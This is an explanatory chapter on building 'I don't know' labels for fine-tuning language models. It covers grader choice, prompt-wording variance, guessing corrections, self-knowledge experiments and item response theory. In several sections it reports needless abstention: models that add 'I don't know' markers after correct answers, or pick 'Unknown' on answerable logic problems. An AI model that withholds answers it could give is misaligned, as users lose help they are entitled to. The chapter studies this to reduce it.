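*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) shows how the choice of grader affects the trained model. Its method, Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning, scores each training question from five answers sampled at temperature 0.7, with three new worked examples drawn for the prompt each time. The model is Llama 3.2 3B, and the questions come from HaluEval (general knowledge), MedQA (medicine) and SciQ (science).

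The researchers graded the samples in three ways. Exact match requires the answer to be the same as the gold answer. ROUGE measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with the gold answer's and accepts answers above a threshold. The third method uses a model, Gemma 3 12B, to check whether the answer means the same as the gold answer. One human annotator judged 500 responses for comparison. On HaluEval, exact match agreed with the annotator 63% of the time, ROUGE 82% and the model grader 93%. On MedQA, the figures were 71%, 84% and 94%. The ROUGE thresholds had been chosen to agree with the annotator as closely as possible, so the ROUGE figures are somewhat inflated.

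The target for every question is the gold answer, followed by a marker meaning "I don't know" if all five samples are wrong. The trained model so learns to answer first and then add the marker if it is unsure, much as in the main R-Tuning method. In the table, a needless marker is one that follows a correct answer. The last column is calculated from the study's other results, except in the rows for the model grader.

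| Dataset | Grader | Training questions scored zero (%) | Correct answers with a needless marker (%) | Wrong answers with a marker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Exact match | 66.8 | 25.4 | 73 |
| HaluEval | ROUGE | 49.8 | 14.5 | 50 |
| HaluEval | Model | 47.7 | 11.4 | 56 |
| MedQA | Exact match | 88.0 | 49.3 | 71 |
| MedQA | ROUGE | 80.3 | 37.7 | 59 |
| MedQA | Model | 67.3 | 21.6 | 51 |
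| SciQ | Exact match | 40.0 | 19.0 | 51 |
| SciQ | ROUGE | 25.8 | 11.0 | 39 |
| SciQ | Model | 14.4 | 3.7 | 22 |

On SciQ, exact match gave 40.0% of the questions a score of zero, compared with 14.4% for the model grader, even though both graded the same model. After training, 19.0% of correct answers had needless markers with exact match, compared with 3.7% with the model grader. The pattern was the same on the other datasets and in a second set of runs with Qwen 2.5 3B.

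The graders also change how many questions receive the marker, so this is weaker evidence for better grading than it appears to be. A model trained on fewer markers will use fewer of them, whether or not they are on the right questions. The last column shows that this happened. On SciQ, the share of wrong answers with a marker fell from 51% to 22%.

If we count every marked answer as an abstention, the model grader's labels led to about 10 more correct answers per 100 SciQ questions than exact match did, but also about 10 more wrong ones. This is an improvement only if the developer's λ, the weight of a wrong answer relative to a correct one, is below about 1. The threshold is about 0.3 on HaluEval and 0.4 on MedQA.

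A fairer comparison is between ROUGE and the model grader on HaluEval, because they gave nearly the same share of questions a score of zero (49.8% and 47.7%). Here the model grader's labels led to fewer needless markers and more markers on wrong answers, so better grading probably did help, though much less than it appeared to on SciQ. The comparison still favours the model grader a little, because the researchers also used it to score all the trained models, so any mistake it makes consistently is in both its labels and the test.

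The study also varied how much each question counts in training. By default, a question with *k* correct samples out of five has the weight (*k* + 1)/6, so the questions the model answers correctly most often count most. The alternatives were equal weights and a reversed scheme in which those questions count least.

| Weighting | Weight at 0 of 5 | Weight at 5 of 5 | Needless markers, HaluEval (%) | Needless markers, MedQA (%) | Needless markers, SciQ (%) |
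|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions count most | 1/6 | 1 | 11.4 | 21.6 | 3.7 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 22.3 | 41.8 | 8.0 |
| Known questions count least | 1 | 1/6 | 25.5 | 45.9 | 11.1 |

The three rows use the same labels but differ in how strongly they train the model to use the marker. On MedQA, questions with a marker carry 41% of the training weight under the default scheme, 67% with equal weights and 76% under the reversed scheme. The researchers conclude that the default scheme balances accuracy and uncertainty best, but much of its advantage in avoiding needless markers could come simply from giving the marker less weight.

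### Several wordings instead of one

A single prompt is another source of systematic error if the label is supposed to hold for other ways of asking the question. Let *p*<sub>*w*</sub> be the success probability with wording *w*, and let *p̄* be its average over all the wordings that matter. The variance of one graded answer to a randomly worded question then splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\left[p_w(1-p_w)\right]}_{W,\ \text{within a wording}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w(p_w)}_{B,\ \text{between wordings}}$$

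With *J* randomly chosen wordings and *n* samples from each, the variance of the sampled accuracy as an estimate of *p̄* is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{B}{J} + \frac{W}{Jn}$$

More samples per wording reduce only the term with *W*. The term with *B* shrinks only if the pipeline uses more wordings.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time with half the wordings and 20% with the other half. Then *p̄* is 0.5, *B* is 0.09 and *W* is 0.16.

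| Samples | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 10 from one wording | 0.33 |
| Unlimited from one wording | 0.30 |
| 1 from each of 3 wordings | 0.29 |
| 2 from each of 5 wordings | 0.18 |
| 1 from each of 10 wordings | 0.16 |

Two samples from each of five wordings give a much more accurate estimate here than ten samples from one wording. Even one answer to each of three wordings gives a more accurate estimate than any number of answers to one. The advantage is small when the wording matters little. If the two success rates were 0.6 and 0.4, the standard error would be 0.18 for ten samples from one wording and 0.16 for two samples from each of five.

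Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning follows the same logic by drawing new worked examples before each sample, although it keeps the wording of the question fixed. A developer who will only use one fixed prompt does not have this problem and should sample from that prompt.

### How much the prompt matters in practice

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions, using deterministic decoding so that differences would come from the wording and not from sampling. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed, from 38.3% with the original wording to 37.4% across paraphrases. But it answered 49.2% of the questions correctly in at least one wording and only 25.0% in all of them. For about a quarter of the questions, a label based on one greedy answer would therefore depend on which wording the developer used.

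Small models' answers can be less stable when a question is reworded. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama 3 8B answered 51.0% of the questions correctly in at least one wording and 13.1% in all of them. Some of these changes may reflect small differences in meaning, since human annotators confirmed 92–98% of the paraphrases they checked, depending on the dataset. The models could also decline to answer, so some changes from correct to "not correct" are abstentions. Larger models and models that reason before answering were more consistent, but still far from perfect.

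Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid grading. They ran seven models with 12 prompt templates, which changed the instructions and format but not the question. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 under conventional scoring and 0.005 with a model grader. A poor grader can make a model look sensitive to prompts because some prompts elicit answers in a form that the grader fails to recognise.

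For single factual questions, however, the two studies nearly agree. When humans checked GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions, the result varied across the 12 templates for 12% of the questions. Faghih and colleagues' figures for the same model imply that the result varied between wordings for 14% of questions. The model always gets most of the stable questions wrong. Of the questions it answered correctly in at least one wording, it answered only 37% correctly in every wording. A high overall rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that "known" labels are stable.

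In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much of the variance in correctness comes from the question and how much from the prompt, mostly on multiple-choice tests. They changed the prompts by paraphrasing them or by adding typos, extra characters or irrelevant context. These changes accounted for roughly half the variance for most open models and over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The figures are upper bounds because each prompt was run only once, so any sampling noise counts as an effect of the prompt. Typos and other changes to words lowered scores by 6 to 9 percentage points at worst, whereas paraphrasing lowered them by about one point or less for most models. Users make many more typos than trivia datasets contain, so labels made from clean questions may overstate what the model can answer in use.

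None of these three studies isolates the effect of worked examples or temperature. The best evidence on worked examples is still SliCK's MaybeKnown grade, which covers the 23% of questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding with some sets of examples but not others.

The effect of temperature follows partly from the sampling formula. If a question has two possible one-token answers and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1, that probability falls to 0.36 at temperature 0.7, 0.12 at 0.2, and 0 under greedy decoding. The chance of at least one correct answer in ten samples falls from 99% at temperature 1 to 71% at 0.2. If the correct answer starts at 0.6 instead, lowering the temperature raises its probability, and the chance that all ten samples are correct rises from 0.6% at temperature 1 to 29% at 0.2. Two pipelines with the same cutoff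 but different temperatures can therefore reach different results for the same question, however many samples they draw.

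## Question difficulty is not the same as model knowledge

Even without grading errors, a model's sampled accuracy reflects both what the model knows and how hard the question is to answer correctly. Difficulty depends on the population answering the question. If 90 of 100 models answer correctly, the question is easy for that population, though it may be hard for another. Item response theory gives each question a number for this difficulty. Knowledge is a relation between one model and one fact, so whether a model knows the fact doesn't depend on how the other 99 answer.

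Models are usually less likely to know the answers to harder questions, because most models learn the facts that appear often in training text. But a model can also know obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled about 60% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues took from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages. A model can also lack an easy fact, as when it names Seattle as the capital of Washington state. Training models to abstain on hard questions and answer easy ones would make them withhold obscure facts they know and keep answering easy questions they get wrong.

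### How the form of a question changes the score

The success probability *p* depends on exactly what the question asks. Suppose a model knows that a chemist was born in May 1923 but not on which day. It will get the year right every time but the full date only by luck. Questions that combine several facts are harder than any of their parts. If the model recalls each of three facts 80% of the time, independently, it can answer a question that needs all three only 51% of the time. Ambiguity also lowers *p*. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of a dataset that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" gets no credit.

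The number of possible answers can matter most of all. Take the question "Which genus contains more species: Fallopia or Nicandra?" A model that knows nothing about either plant and picks at random is right half the time. If the pipeline draws five answers, as Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning does, the chance of at least one correct answer is

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

A rule that requires at least one correct answer out of five will therefore label the question "known" 97% of the time. Requiring all five to be correct lowers this to 3%, but only if the model picks at random each time. A model may instead give the same name in every sample, perhaps because that name comes first, and so score either five out of five or zero. If its choice is unrelated to the right answer, it will pass even the strictest rule on half of such questions.

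### Correcting for guesses

Exam designers have long used a simple correction for guessing. Let *k* be the chance that the model knows the answer (a probability here, not the count of correct samples), and *g* the chance that a guess is right. If the model knows the answer, it is always correct. If it doesn't, which happens with probability 1 − *k*, it is correct with probability *g*. Adding the two cases gives

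$$p = k + (1-k)\,g \qquad\text{and so}\qquad k = \frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

With two options and random guessing, *g* is 0.5, so a success rate *p* of 0.5 means *k* = 0, and a rate of 0.8 means *k* = 0.6. For an open question with thousands of plausible answers, *g* is close to zero and *k* nearly equals *p*.

On two-option questions, a model can meet a cutoff of 0.1 on *p* without knowing anything, because pure guessing already gives 0.5. The formula gives a cutoff of 0.55 for a developer who wants *k* to be at least 0.1. Whether to correct for guessing depends on the purpose of the label. The scoring rule with λ uses *p*, because a lucky guess helps the user as much as a remembered fact. If the aim is for the model to state only what it knows, *k* is the relevant quantity.

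The correction misleads when *g* is wrong, and *g* is rarely one divided by the number of options. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a four-option test. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. A model that knows nothing about the award can still rule out Golden Gate because it is a bridge, which raises its chance of guessing correctly above one in four.

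GPT-4o got 63.7% of these questions right. If it guesses among all four options when it doesn't know the answer, the formula gives *k* = 0.52. If it can always rule out one option, *k* is 0.46, and if it can rule out two, *k* is 0.27. GPT-4o could therefore know about half the answers or only about a quarter of them and get the same score.

The formula assumes that a model without the fact guesses, so it fails when the model has a false belief that draws it to the wrong answer. A model that is right only 20% of the time on two-option questions gets *k* = −0.6, which is meaningless as a probability. The formula is also unreliable for single questions, since a model that guesses five times and happens to be right each time gets *k* = 1. Like the correction for grading errors, it works better on averages over many questions.

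### Learning which questions look hard

A model trained on "known" and "unknown" labels could learn to abstain by detecting whether it can recall the fact, or by recognizing kinds of questions that are usually hard, such as those about minor officials. Either would reduce errors on a test set that resembles the training data.

The second route can be quite effective. Seo and colleagues gave questions to a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, roughly 350 times fewer than Llama 3 8B, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama's hidden states. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a question Llama gets right above one it gets wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5.

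The highest figure came from ParaRel, a set of short factual questions on which Llama got nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others. When Seo and colleagues split the data so that the training and test questions came from different domains, the encoder's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and that of a probe on Llama's hidden states fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The probe's lead over the encoder grew from 6 to 13 points, so the hidden states contained information that the question alone did not, but much less than the original score of 0.89 suggested.

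A model that abstains from history questions because it is bad at history is using a kind of self-knowledge, and it will avoid many errors. But anyone who has seen the model's results could learn the same rule, and the rule can't identify the history questions the model can answer.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) raised this question in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which introduced the P(IK) training described earlier. They noted that a model trained this way could be learning "how hard is this question in general?" rather than whether it knows the answer. To test this, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with identical architecture. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset. The other had seen that dataset once, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

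Both models got many of the same TriviaQA questions right, so the comparison used the 650 questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did.

| Question set | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| The 826 that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave the higher average to the questions it could answer itself. If the models had learned only general difficulty, both would have given the higher average to the same set, whichever was easier. They had therefore learned something about their own knowledge, but not much, since the gap was only about six percentage points. Each model's average was also below 0.5 on questions it had answered correctly.

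### Abstention that follows confidence

P(IK) is a prediction, and a model might make good predictions without using them to decide when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues studied the decision itself. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 of the four-option questions with no way to abstain, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option, adjusted on separate questions to match its accuracy. This was its confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and fitted the model

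$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + b_1 C + b_2 D$$

where *P* is the chance that GPT-4o abstains, *C* is its confidence from the first round and *D* is a score for the question's difficulty. The coefficients show how strongly each factor predicts abstention when the other is held fixed.

Confidence predicted abstention far better than difficulty did. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, while difficulty had only a marginal effect after controlling for confidence (*p* = 0.053). The researchers also fitted a larger statistical model that included measures of topic and of how easily a search could find the answer. In that model, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any other factor. In a later round, they instructed GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. The standardised effects were then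 1.09 for confidence, 1.03 for the threshold and 0.05 for difficulty.

The study measured question difficulty from GPT-4o's own answers, not from those of a population. The researchers asked GPT-4o each question 20 times at temperature 0.8, with the options shuffled, and took the share of correct answers. A labelling pipeline would treat that share as a measure of GPT-4o's knowledge. The results therefore show that GPT-4o's abstentions follow its confidence in one particular answer much more closely than its success rate over repeated attempts. They don't rule out that abstention reflects the difficulty of the question, because GPT-4o's confidence could still be highest on questions that every model finds easy. Adding the accuracy of several other models to the regression would test this.

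In the second part of the study, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly by adding a vector to its hidden states that pointed from low-confidence cases towards high-confidence ones. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. They had chosen the cases partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so the vector may also carry a tendency to abstain that is separate from confidence.

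The signal seems to have little to do with what Gemma knows. As the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If low confidence had marked the questions it couldn't answer, accuracy would have fallen much further. Letting GPT-4o abstain removed about 34 correct answers and 23 wrong ones per 100 questions, which is a net gain only if λ is above about 1.5.

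### Adding an "Unknown" option

Offering models an option to abstain can lead them to abstain on questions that have a definite answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic problems. Each problem states some facts and asks whether a conclusion is true or false, and all of them had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

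On four-option questions, the models chose the same "Unknown" option only 0.2% to 7.4% of the time. Those questions were mostly easier, but that doesn't fully explain the low rates, because the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time even on LogiQA, a four-option reasoning test on which they scored only 51–73%. On the true/false problems, replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" gave almost the same abstention rate. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty."

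Ling and colleagues then took the problems on which the models had abstained and asked them again without the extra option. The models got about 66% right, and the researchers conclude that they could have answered these problems all along. The guessing correction makes the result less striking. With *g* = 0.5,

$$k = \frac{0.66 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.32$$

So the models could solve about a third of the problems they had abstained on, and did no better than a coin toss on the rest. A third is still a lot of needless abstention, but it doesn't show that most abstentions were needless.

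Some of the "Unknown" answers may be mistakes in logic rather than abstentions. In both logic datasets, "Unknown" is the correct answer to other problems, where the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that fails to find a proof may choose it as its verdict. When Ling and colleagues asked the models to explain their choice, at least 94.6% of the explanations were that the problem was unanswerable, as expected if the models had made this mistake. The result may therefore not fully apply to trivia questions, where "Unknown" isn't a correct answer. This is another reason to measure knowledge for labelling with a prompt that doesn't offer an option to abstain.

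Abstention also rose with the number of steps in the proof. The prompt partly caused these abstentions, so a rise in abstention with difficulty does not by itself show that a model knows its limits.

### From harder questions to known limits

In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) draw the stronger conclusion from the same kind of pattern. They train a model with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model reasons, judges its own reasoning, and then gives an answer or says "I don't know". It makes 16 attempts at each problem. If at least one is correct, the problem counts as within the model's reach and training penalises abstention. Otherwise, training rewards abstention.

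After training, a model with 7 billion parameters abstained more often on harder problems.

| Test | Difficulty | Abstention rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2 steps | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 3–4 steps | 5.4 |
| GSM8K | 5 or more steps | 14.8 |
| MATH | Level 1 | 3.2 |
| MATH | Level 3 | 15.1 |
| MATH | Level 5 | 31.8 |

Huang and colleagues say that this confirms "calibrated knowledge-boundary awareness". It does rule out random abstention. But a model that had learned only to recognise long or advanced problems would produce the same table, even if it had no information about its own abilities. To tell the two apart, one would have to check whether, among problems of the same difficulty, the model abstains on the ones it can't solve.

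Huang and colleagues offer better evidence in a second test. They sampled 64 new attempts per question and counted a question as out of reach if all of them failed. On MATH, 78.4% of the model's abstentions were on out-of-reach questions, and it abstained on 65.7% of all such questions. The model abstained on 17.3% of questions overall, which implies that about 21% of the questions were out of reach. Its abstentions were therefore nearly four times as likely to fall on an out-of-reach question as random abstentions would be.

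The evidence lacks a comparison with a predictor that is given only the question, such as the small encoder that Seo and colleagues used, or with another model's failures. Most 7-billion-parameter models would probably fail the problems that one model of that size fails 64 times in a row. REIN's model does have information that such a predictor lacks, because it decides whether to answer after trying the problem. Of the 262 times it gave no final answer across four tests, 210 came after a draft with a wrong answer and 33 after a correct one. The model may have detected that its attempt had gone badly, which would be real self-assessment, but wrong drafts are also more common on problems that are hard for every model.

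### Training on another model's labels

A more direct experiment is to train a model on another model's labels. It uses two models of similar ability, A and B, with the same questions labeled separately for each. One copy of A trains on A's labels and another trains on B's, then both are tested on what A knows. The first copy should do better if the labels teach A to detect its own knowledge, but both should do about equally well if the labels only teach it what hard questions look like.

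The test has to focus on questions where A and B differ. If they agree on 80% of questions, a perfect predictor of B's results is also right about A 80% of the time, which can hide a real difference. These questions also need more samples than usual, because two models that each have a *p* of 0.5 on a question will disagree half the time by chance when each answers once. Such cases make any self-knowledge look weaker than it is.

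Kadavath and colleagues trained two models, A and B, on the same labels to compare how well each predicted what one of them knew. When the labels described what A knew, both models reached an AUROC of 0.863. When the labels described what B knew, B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846. So only B had an advantage in predicting itself. Results were similar on the questions where the two models differed.

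*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with larger models and found no advantage for a model predicting its own correctness. Llama 3 70B, trained to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly on MMLU, was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B, trained to predict Llama's correctness, was right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have scored about the same. We can't conclude from these two figures that Llama lacks self-knowledge, because both predictors may have learned nothing useful.

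They got a more informative result by training a single model with 8 billion parameters on the records of eight models. It predicted each model's correctness better than a predictor trained on that model's records alone, by 2.2 percentage points on average. The shared predictor had seen about eight times as many examples, but most of them described other models, so much of what decides whether an answer will be correct must be common to all eight.

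Ashuach and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model's hidden states carry some information specific to that model, beyond question difficulty. In standard tests, they found that probes on a model's own hidden states had little or no advantage over probes on another model's. They then looked separately at the questions where the models' results differed. They still trained the probes on all questions, since a probe trained only on disagreements could succeed by predicting the opposite of the other model's result. On TriviaQA, probes on a model's own states predicted better for all four models tested, but only by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on average across layers. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a stored fact.

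In mathematics, another model's states predicted a model's success about as well as its own states did, and sometimes better. This matters for REIN because its main evidence about difficulty comes from mathematics, where a model seems to have the least private information about whether it will succeed.

Studies of self-prediction outside factual questions disagree. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that a model's predictions of its own behaviour matched that behaviour less well (a score of 0.24) than other models' predictions of their own behaviour did (0.35). However, the 0.35 score uses an average over several models, which removes noise that a single model's predictions still contain. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's own explanations of its answers helped others predict its behaviour better than explanations by models from other families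 did, even when those other models were stronger.

These experiments all measure predictions, so they don't show what happens when the training target is "I don't know". To test this, a developer could fine-tune one copy of model A on A's own labels and another on model B's. Both sets would need the same share of "unknown" labels, because a larger share would raise abstention regardless of which questions had them. The developer would then compare how often each copy abstains on questions that only A knows and on questions that only B knows. If the two copies abstain at similar rates on each group, A has learned general difficulty, and developers could reuse one model's labels for another instead of sampling again. If the copy trained on A's labels answers more of the questions that only A knows, labelling each model separately is worth the extra sampling.

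## Item response theory and latent ability

A question's difficulty can help a labelling pipeline that has only a few samples, even though difficulty describes a population of answerers and a label should describe one model. If nearly every model can name the capital of France, the next one probably can too, and the pipeline only has to check that expectation against the model's five sampled answers. Item response theory (IRT), which exam designers developed for scoring tests, turns such expectations into probabilities.

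No published honesty dataset appears to take its labels from IRT, so using it this way is a proposal. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) comes close by proposing test items that measure dispositions, such as whether a model's confidence matches its correctness, but these are for testing models rather than labelling training data. The evidence on how IRT might perform comes from studies of benchmarks and school pupils.

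### From ability and difficulty to a probability

IRT starts from a table with a row for each answerer (here, a model) and a column for each item (here, a question). An entry can be right or wrong. *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that it can also be the share of correct answers over several samples. A labelling pipeline already fills in one row of this table.

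The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, gives each model *i* an ability θ<sub>*i*</sub> and each question *j* a difficulty *b*<sub>*j*</sub>. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 0.5, and it rises as ability increases. Ability is latent, meaning that statisticians can't observe it directly and must infer it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, define it as performance on one benchmark under one test procedure and warn against reading it as general intelligence.

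The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a*<sub>*j*</sub>, which sets how sharply the chance of success changes with ability:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}, \qquad a_j > 0$$

The table shows the chance of success for a model with θ = 1.

| Difficulty *b* | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

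The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor *c*<sub>*j*</sub>, the chance of success for a model with very low ability:

$$P_{ij} = c_j + (1-c_j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

This has the same form as the guessing correction, with *c* in place of *g*. On a two-option question with *c* = 0.5, the 0.18 in the table would rise to 0.59.

A fitted floor can come from the grader instead of from models guessing. The formula for the apparent rate, *p*<sub>app</sub>, describes a curve with a floor of 1 − *Sp* and a ceiling of *Se*, the same shape as a four-parameter IRT model.

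Extra parameters do not always improve an item response model enough to justify including them. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared these models on eight safety benchmarks, using responses from up to 192 language models and counting a safe or truthful response as correct. They made the comparison with AIC and BIC, which reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. Adding a guessing floor improved AIC on only one benchmark, HarmBench, where they suspect the judge was lenient, and adding a ceiling improved it on none.

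Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested whether all questions in a benchmark have equal discrimination, with mixed results. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. Comparing the models by AIC gave the same result, but by BIC the equal-discrimination model was better on seven of the eight. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter for every question, and with about 170 language models in the panel, the penalty for each extra parameter is roughly 5 points under BIC and 2 under AIC. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues keep the two-parameter model because the fitted discriminations differ about tenfold within each benchmark. Discrimination probably does vary between questions, but 170 language models are barely enough to estimate it for each one.

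### Why the fit needs a panel of models

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 18% of the time, and *a* is 1.5. An ability of 1 with a difficulty of 2 produces that rate, but so does −1 with 0, or 3 with 4, because the formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty. More samples would make the 18% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish between these pairs. One model's answers therefore cannot show whether the model is weak or the question is hard.

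Other models' answers can show how hard a question is. If 90 of 100 models answer one question correctly and only 10 answer another correctly, the second is harder for that panel, and a model's ability can be estimated from which questions it gets right. The panel has to consist of different models. Asking the same model again reduces noise, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, but doesn't add an independent answerer. Several fine-tuned versions of one base model also add less than their number suggests, because their answers aren't fully independent.

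Even a large panel leaves the scale itself open. For any number *m* and any positive number *s*, the changes

$$\theta' = \frac{\theta-m}{s}, \qquad b' = \frac{b-m}{s}, \qquad a' = s\,a$$

leave *a*(θ − *b*) the same, and with it every predicted probability. By convention, statisticians often set the panel's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the panel's average, so the same model gets a different θ in a stronger panel.

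To fit the parameters, they look for the values that make the whole table as probable as possible. If model *i* gave *k*<sub>*ij*</sub> correct answers to question *j* in *m*<sub>*ij*</sub> samples, the quantity to maximise is

$$L = \prod_i \prod_j P_{ij}^{\,k_{ij}}\,(1-P_{ij})^{\,m_{ij}-k_{ij}}$$

Multiplying the probabilities assumes local independence: once we know a model's ability and the parameters of the questions, its result on one question must not help us predict its result on another. Two questions about the same fact break this assumption. A model that can name Bobby Paterson as the bassist of Love and Money is more likely to know which band he formed than we would predict from its ability alone.

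Repeated samples of the same question also violate the assumption that answers are independent given ability. If a model knows an unexpected fact, all ten of its samples will be correct, and the formula treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence about the model's general ability instead of one.

Researchers maximise *L*, or something close to it, in different ways. Takayama and Shimizu adjust the abilities with the question parameters fixed, then adjust the question parameters with the abilities fixed, and repeat until neither changes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat abilities as draws from a bell curve and average over them while fitting the question parameters. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters instead of searching for the best one. They then hold the question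 parameters fixed and estimate only θ for each new model. A developer could use published question difficulties in the same way to estimate θ for a model that needs labels.

### The parameters that labels need are the hardest to estimate

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in ability estimates shrank with the square root of the number of questions, and the error in question parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models. Benchmarks have thousands of questions but often only dozens of models, so they estimate abilities well and the parameters of individual questions poorly. This is a problem for honesty labels because each label depends on an individual question.

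Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied this problem in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The fitting methods that can handle large benchmarks gave unreliable results for individual questions and for rankings when the panel was small or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites their finding that 30 models are too few to recover question parameters well. It also follows their advice to simulate data from one's own fitted item response model and check whether a new fit recovers the known values. Some studies use fewer models, such as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, in which Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on a benchmark and applied a two-parameter analysis to it.

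The effect on a prediction can be large. In the running example, a difficulty of 2 gives a predicted success rate of 0.18. If the true difficulty is 1.5, the predicted rate is 0.32, and if it is 2.5, the predicted rate is 0.10.

Small panels also produce extreme discrimination estimates. If every model above a certain ability gets a question right and every model below it gets it wrong, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues restrain these estimates with priors that favour moderate values. To test this, they split their panel in half, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and refitted them in the other. Without the priors, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. With the priors, the items kept 68% and 76%. In labelling, an inflated discrimination would make predictions far too certain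 by pushing them towards 0 or 1.

### A prior for each question

Suppose a panel gives a question the difficulty *b* = 2 and discrimination *a* = 1.5, and the model to be labelled has shown an ability of θ = 1 on other questions. The predicted success probability is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5(1-2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.5}} \approx 0.18$$

The developer can use this prediction as the mean of a Beta prior and has to decide how many trials it is worth. Call that weight κ (kappa). After *k* correct answers in *m* samples, the estimate of *p* is

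$$\frac{\kappa \hat P + k}{\kappa + m}$$

With κ = 10, the prior counts as 1.82 correct answers in ten trials. Five failures in a row give an estimate of 1.82/15, or 0.12, and five successes give 6.82/15, or 0.45.

Because this prior has a separate prediction for each question, it can change the order of questions that have equal numbers of samples, which a prior shared by the whole dataset cannot do. Suppose the model answers three of five samples correctly on the hard question above and two of five on an easy one with *b* = −1, where the predicted rate is 0.95. The estimates are 0.32 for the hard question and 0.77 for the easy one, which reverses their order.

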